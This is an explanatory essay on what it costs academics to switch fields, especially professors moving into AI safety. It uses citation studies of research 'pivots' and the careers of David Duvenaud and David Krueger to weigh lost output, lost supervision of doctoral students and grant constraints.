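Suppose there are only three venues: a computer vision conference, a general machine-learning conference and a journal about AI risk. A professor's earlier papers split their references evenly between the first two, so the past shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0). A new paper has shares of (0, 0.25, 0.75). Multiplying the two lists venue by venue and adding the products gives 0.125. The lengths of the lists are √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.707 and √(0.25² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.791, so the similarity is 0.125 / (0.707 × 0.791) ≈ 0.22 and the pivot size is about 0.78. If the new shares were (0.4, 0.6, 0), the pivot size would be about 0.02.

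Because of the three-year window, the score falls even if the professor never goes back to the old subject. If a professor cited only old venues until the end of 2022 and only new ones from 2023, at a steady rate, their papers would score 1 in 2023, 0.55 in 2024, 0.11 in 2025 and 0 in 2026, when they would no longer count as changing subject. So the penalty mainly describes the move from one subject to another, and is much less informative about the years after it. However, Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty when they compared papers with the author's whole earlier career.

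### How large the penalty is

According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, 7.4 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest pivots. Other measures in the study show the same pattern.

| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Share that became hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
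| Citations, compared with the average for the field and year | About 30% above | About 55% below |
| Average citation rank | 58th percentile | 36th percentile |
| Preprints from 2015–2018 that were later published | Nearly all | About two-thirds |

The last row matters because the other three leave out papers that no journal or conference accepted. If only two-thirds of the most distant drafts get published and 2.2 percent of those become hits, a distant draft has about a 1.5 percent chance of becoming one.

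Some of this gap exists because people who make large pivots differ from people who make small ones. Comparing each author's papers only with that author's other papers removes those differences. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 7.5 percentage points across all authors, but by 4.1 points when each author's papers were compared with each other.

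The within-author figure is the better guide to what a professor gives up. At face value, it implies that a paper with a pivot size of 0.78 instead of 0.02 is about 3.1 percentage points (0.76 × 4.1) less likely to be a hit, meaning a highly cited paper. A lab would lose about one hit for every 32 papers it published, or one every four years if it published eight papers a year. This assumes that the papers stayed that far from the lab's earlier work.

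Established professors may lose slightly more than beginners. In estimates for papers from 2010, which don't adjust for differences between authors, the gap between the smallest and largest pivots was 6.4 points for someone who had just started publishing and about 8.5 points for someone 20 years into a career. When researchers entered a new broad field, one of 22 in the study's database, their pivot size typically rose from about 0.5 to 0.7 and their chance of a hit fell by roughly 40 percent. Lionel Levine's move from probability to AI would probably count as such a switch, but a computer vision professor who took up red teaming would still be in computing.

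### Is the change of subject to blame?

Researchers may change subject because their work is already going badly, in which case the move would be blamed for an earlier problem. To deal with this, Hill and colleagues studied people who had a reason to move because of someone else's mistake. When a journal retracts a paper, researchers who were building on it may need a new topic.

The team compared 18,505 authors who had cited a paper at least twice before its retraction with authors who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the second group's, and its chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points. In a wider group that had cited the retracted paper at least once, the changes were 0.025 and 0.4 points. The people with stronger reason to move went further, and their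 chance of a hit fell more, as one would expect if moving caused the fall.

This is good evidence that moving can hurt, but it doesn't reliably show how much a big move hurts. Dividing 0.7 by 0.037 implies a loss of 19 percentage points over the full range of pivot sizes, which is more than a typical paper can lose, since its chance of being a hit is only 5 percent. A retraction might also do damage apart from causing researchers to move, for example by making reviewers doubt everything in the area.

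A smaller test in psychology strengthens that suspicion. In 2015, a large project repeated experiments from 100 papers, and 64 failed to replicate. Among 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those 64 papers, pivot size rose by only 0.014, but the chance of a hit fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the rise, as before, gives a loss of more than 100 percentage points for a one-unit increase in pivot size, which is impossible. Either the estimate is very noisy or something besides the change of direction was hurting these researchers.

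The professors who turned to safety were also in a different position. Yoshua Bengio's earlier work had not collapsed, and he left it partly because it might succeed. A researcher who chooses to change subjects can wait for a promising question, as Scott Aaronson did, and may lose less than one who has to leave in a hurry.

An evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research papers, raised four concerns about an earlier version of the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, list them as under-explored benefits of pivoting, the timing of rewards, changing journal preferences, and the choice of journals instead of fields to measure distance. The published supplement answers some of these better than others:

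- **Timing.** Work on a new subject might simply take longer to be recognised. But the penalty looks similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years.
- **Journals or fields.** The penalty also appears when the researchers replace 40,225 journals with 154 fields. That measure is much cruder, and only 5 percent of papers score above 0.5 on it.
- **Journal preferences.** Among papers that one author published in the same journal, the full range of pivot sizes still goes with a 3.1-point lower chance of a hit. So most of the within-author penalty isn't explained by where the papers appeared, though readers' tastes could have changed along with editors'.
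- **Benefits.** This objection largely stands. Counting citations to the newcomer's papers misses what other people gain from the newcomer's methods.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) mentions the physicists who turned to biology and helped to launch molecular biology. This could be important for AI safety, because a few successes like that might benefit a field enough to make up for many papers that hardly anyone cites, without helping most of the people who moved.

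### Is safety more like COVID-19 or deep learning?

The pandemic is probably the closest parallel in the *Nature* study to the turn to AI safety, because in both cases an urgent problem attracted people from many subjects at short notice. In 2020, a researcher who had modelled crime patterns wrote a paper on forecasting the spread of the virus, which had a pivot size of 0.95. A paper on a possible vaccine, by someone who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines, scored 0.51. A paper by a researcher who had already studied a related coronavirus in camels scored 0.18.

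Physics World reports that the team compared 83,000 COVID-19 papers with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. The papers were too recent to have gathered many citations, so the researchers judged each one by how often its journal had published highly cited work. COVID-19 papers did better than average, as one might expect given the interest in the subject. But they did worse the further their authors had moved from their earlier research, and this penalty offset much of the advantage. COVID-19 papers had 28 percent more authors than was usual in their fields, but larger teams and new co-authors didn't remove the penalty.

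Larger pivots were associated with less successful journals in about 60 percent of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90 percent for other papers from 2020. Some fields had few COVID-19 papers, so chance may explain part of the difference. Newcomers may also be at less of a disadvantage when almost everyone is new to the subject.

A professor who took up alignment in 2023 may have received a similar burst of attention. But many pandemic papers were probably one-offs, while a turn to safety is meant to last. The main citation results also end in 2015 and the comparison across fields in 2019, well before ChatGPT. Reviewers may not treat newcomers to alignment as they treated newcomers to other subjects in the 1990s.

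Pivot size is also a doubtful measure of change in machine learning. It can be too low because many safety papers appear at the same conferences as other machine-learning papers. A professor who stopped making classifiers more accurate and started testing whether chatbots deceive people could go on citing much the same venues, and so have a very small pivot size.

Pivot size can also be too high, because the database treats each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. Suppose a researcher never changes subject and cites only one annual conference. The earlier papers cite the 2020, 2021 and 2022 meetings equally. The new paper gives 20 percent of its references to each of those and 40 percent to the 2023 meeting. Its pivot size is about 0.35. Hill and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Of 153 fields, ten show no penalty, and the three largest of those ten are small branches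 of computing. The bigger branches of computing show the usual penalty.

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, reached a rather different result for machine learning itself. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012. Late in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition competition so clearly that the field began to move to deep learning. The study compares how well researchers who stayed close to their earlier work did over the next ten years with how well those who moved away from it did.

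Bao and colleagues scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the titles and abstracts of their new and old papers, using a program that represents meaning and not just shared words. Someone who applied deep learning to a familiar problem would count as having moved, even if they still cited papers from the same conferences. Professors who kept their methods but changed their questions would probably count as having moved too.

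After 2013, researchers who scored 10 points higher on persistence published about 0.28 more papers a year at the two conferences, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower for citations. By that estimate, a professor who moved further from earlier work and scored 20 points lower on persistence than a colleague would publish roughly one fewer paper every two years, and those papers would rank about 3.5 percentile points higher.

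The evidence that changing topics reduces output is stronger than the evidence that it increases citations. The researchers matched 926 pairs of people with similar records before 2013, and the more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year. The difference in citation rank was only about one point and could easily have been chance. In the main analysis, people who stayed put had almost no citation disadvantage until 2015, but it grew after that, so a professor who judged the move after two years would have seen mostly the drop in output.

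The popularity of deep-learning topics accounted for only about a fifth of that disadvantage. Persistent researchers did worse even than others working on the same topic in the same year. But people choose whether to move, and those who moved furthest may have had the most transferable skills.

Which study is more relevant depends on where a professor started. In machine learning, large language models have changed what much of the field works on, and a professor who turns to safety usually starts studying those models. Staying with the old subject would probably have had drawbacks too. For example, models had largely mastered Sam Bowman's sentence-reasoning tests. Probability and geometry didn't become obsolete when ChatGPT came out, so the *Nature* study seems the better guide for a mathematician.

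Neither study measures whether safety research helps prevent a catastrophe. An evaluation that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model could justify the move even if nobody cites it, and a widely cited safety paper may not make anyone safer. A professor who moved to help prevent a catastrophe might accept the whole citation penalty without thinking the move a mistake, but it would still have taken time away from the earlier research.

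### What happened to David Duvenaud's earlier work

David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto was already well known when he turned to safety. He had shared a best-paper award in 2018 for neural ordinary differential equations, which replace a network's separate layers with a continuous process. His CV, last updated in June 2026, shows what happened to his work on this and other subjects.

From June 2023 to October 2024, he led a team of five at Anthropic that built evaluations the company needed for its safety policy. The table shows how many refereed papers his CV lists for each year.

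| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The number fell by more than 80 percent between 2019 and 2022, the year before he took the job at Anthropic. The pandemic and a visiting post at Google from 2020 to 2022 may have contributed. The number rose during his time at Anthropic, helped by papers he wrote with colleagues there.

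The turn is also hard to date. He spoke at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival, as early as 2014, and co-organised a workshop on aligned AI in 2017. His attention may therefore have begun to shift before he changed jobs. If so, the turn could explain part of the earlier fall, though it isn't clear from the CV which part.

His work on differential equations seems to have stopped, though other subjects lasted longer. His last refereed paper on differential equations is from 2022, when he also helped run a workshop on them. Of his nine refereed papers from 2023 to mid-2026, about five are on safety or the social effects of AI. The rest include one on how networks learn and two that use language models to make numerical predictions.

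He pursued another of his old interests outside the university. Between 2015 and 2018 he had co-written papers on using neural networks to represent and design molecules. In August 2022 he co-founded Fable Therapeutics, which designs medicines with generative models, and he advised it until April 2026. By his account, this led to a candidate drug now in trials. He co-founded the company ten months before his job at Anthropic, so it can't have been a response to that job, but it meant that this line of work didn't depend on his lab.

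A company can only partly replace a lab. It can pay for expensive trials that no doctoral student could run, but it has to choose research that might become a product. Nobody was likely to start a company to continue his theoretical work on how networks learn.

His funding was unusually well suited to a change of subject, because research chairs support a person more than a project. Money tied to promised experiments would have been harder to redirect. He has held a Canada Research Chair in Generative Models, worth C$500,000, since 2017, and he received a C$750,000 chair from CIFAR in 2021. He received another C$500,000 chair in 2024, and CIFAR renewed its chair for another C$750,000 in 2026, well after his turn to safety.

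Conferences in his old field lost some unpaid help. From 2017 to 2021 he often served as an area chair, overseeing reviews and recommending which papers to accept. His CV lists no such role after 2021, although he reviewed for ICML in 2025 and 2026. He now advises safety organisations, including Apollo Research and LawZero. His conference work and his publications had both declined before he joined Anthropic.

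In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin suggested that Duvenaud used to do more technical work, and Duvenaud agreed. He also described himself as someone who loves to build things, and he still does build them. In 2026 he co-wrote a report introducing talkie, a 13-billion-parameter "vintage language model from 1930". A professor can return to building models after a few years on other questions, but it would be harder to reassemble a group of students who knew a particular technique.

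### When the supervisor is away

The record contains little about how such a case affects students. Duvenaud was at Anthropic for about sixteen months, more than a quarter of a five-year doctorate. At least one student, Dami Choi, continued to work with him and co-wrote papers with him in 2023 and 2024. The joint papers show that supervision continued, but not how often the two met or what Choi might have done with more of Duvenaud's time.

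David Krueger of the University of Montreal is on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and isn't accepting new students. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. Krueger worked on safety from the start, so his move towards campaigning takes time away from safety research.

Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* still lists him as an assistant professor and core academic member and doesn't mention his leave, so applicants could easily miss it. Bengio also isn't taking students, so in 2026 an applicant couldn't join either of Montreal's best-known safety researchers. Counting professors who work on safety therefore overstates how many doctoral places there are.

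A year without admissions affects a lab for much longer than a year. A professor who takes two students each autumn and keeps each for five years has a steady group of ten. If the professor skips one autumn, the group falls to eight for five years, until the missing pair would have graduated. Skipping two autumns in a row, as Bowman did, would reduce it to six. Older students also have no newcomers to teach their techniques to.

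When a professor turns to safety, their earlier field may suffer less than their lab. A 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay and others found that outsiders move into a field after its star scientists die. Bao and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that a similar opening can appear while the stars are still active, if those stars don't adapt to a change in the field. By the same reasoning, a leading professor's move to safety could make room in the earlier field for people with other ideas.

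But a professor who moves to safety leaves a field much less completely than one who dies, and can still review papers, sit on hiring committees and come back. Outsiders may take over the subject and answer its questions, but a third-year student who needs comments on a draft may still lose a year.

### Theses, grants and unfinished projects

Students who follow their advisor into safety also have to learn a new subject. The closest large study, by Xiang and colleagues, concerns students who changed discipline when they applied for a doctorate. They examined all 171,347 applications to one large American university's doctoral programmes from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5 percent, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject.

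Allowing for grades and other differences, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a typical 15 percent. Among those who enrolled, it was associated with a 10.7 percent lower rate of graduating at any given time. If 30 of every 100 remaining students who hadn't changed subject graduated in a given year, about 27 of every 100 who had changed would. The two groups had similar numbers of publications and citations.

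So these students mainly lost time. The same may be true of a student who switches to alignment after two years. Moving from computer vision to testing language models is a much shorter step than moving from physics to sociology. But the applicants chose their new subject and started it at the beginning of their doctorate, while a student whose advisor changes direction may not have chosen the new subject and may have to start it partway through.

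An advisor's move to safety may also weaken some students' letters of recommendation. In the same study, having a referee who published in the new subject reduced the admissions penalty by about three-quarters, although on the main measure this could have been due to chance. If committees value such letters, an advisor who moves to safety will write more useful ones for students who want to work on safety, but gradually less useful ones for students finishing a thesis on the old subject. A second advisor who stayed in the old subject would help those finishing students.

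Grants can keep a lab on its old research even when its professor is ready to move. Hill and colleagues found that the larger a paper's pivot, the less likely it was to acknowledge a grant. They consider this natural, since funders usually pay for specific plans. In a lab, it could mean that students paid from an old grant continue the promised work while the professor explores safety in unpaid hours. The old research would then continue for a few years, but with less of the professor's attention.

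Funders can also be slower to change than conferences, according to the research that Bao and colleagues review. Funders' panels tend to prefer proposals that extend established work, so a professor might win prizes for new work and still fail to get money for it. In AI safety, philanthropic funders have partly reversed this by paying specifically for the new subject. A professor with a safety grant and an old government grant has to do the work promised to both funders with one group of students.

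Unfinished projects are the hardest loss to see, because publication lists contain only finished work. Duvenaud's CV still lists a 2023 preprint on a method for simulating quantum systems as unrefereed three years later. The project may have stalled when he went to Anthropic, but reviewers may have rejected the paper, or its authors may have been content with a preprint. Final reports to funders would be more informative, since they compare what a lab promised with what it delivered.

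Universities could reduce some of these problems. Dashun Wang, who co-led the *Nature* study, told Physics World that institutions shouldn't assume a promising researcher will automatically thrive after changing subjects. Wang suggests providing money or protected time to explore, and pairing newcomers with established scholars in the new field. Those measures would help the professor, but students still working on the old subject would need other support, such as guaranteed funding until they finish and a second supervisor who has agreed to read their drafts.
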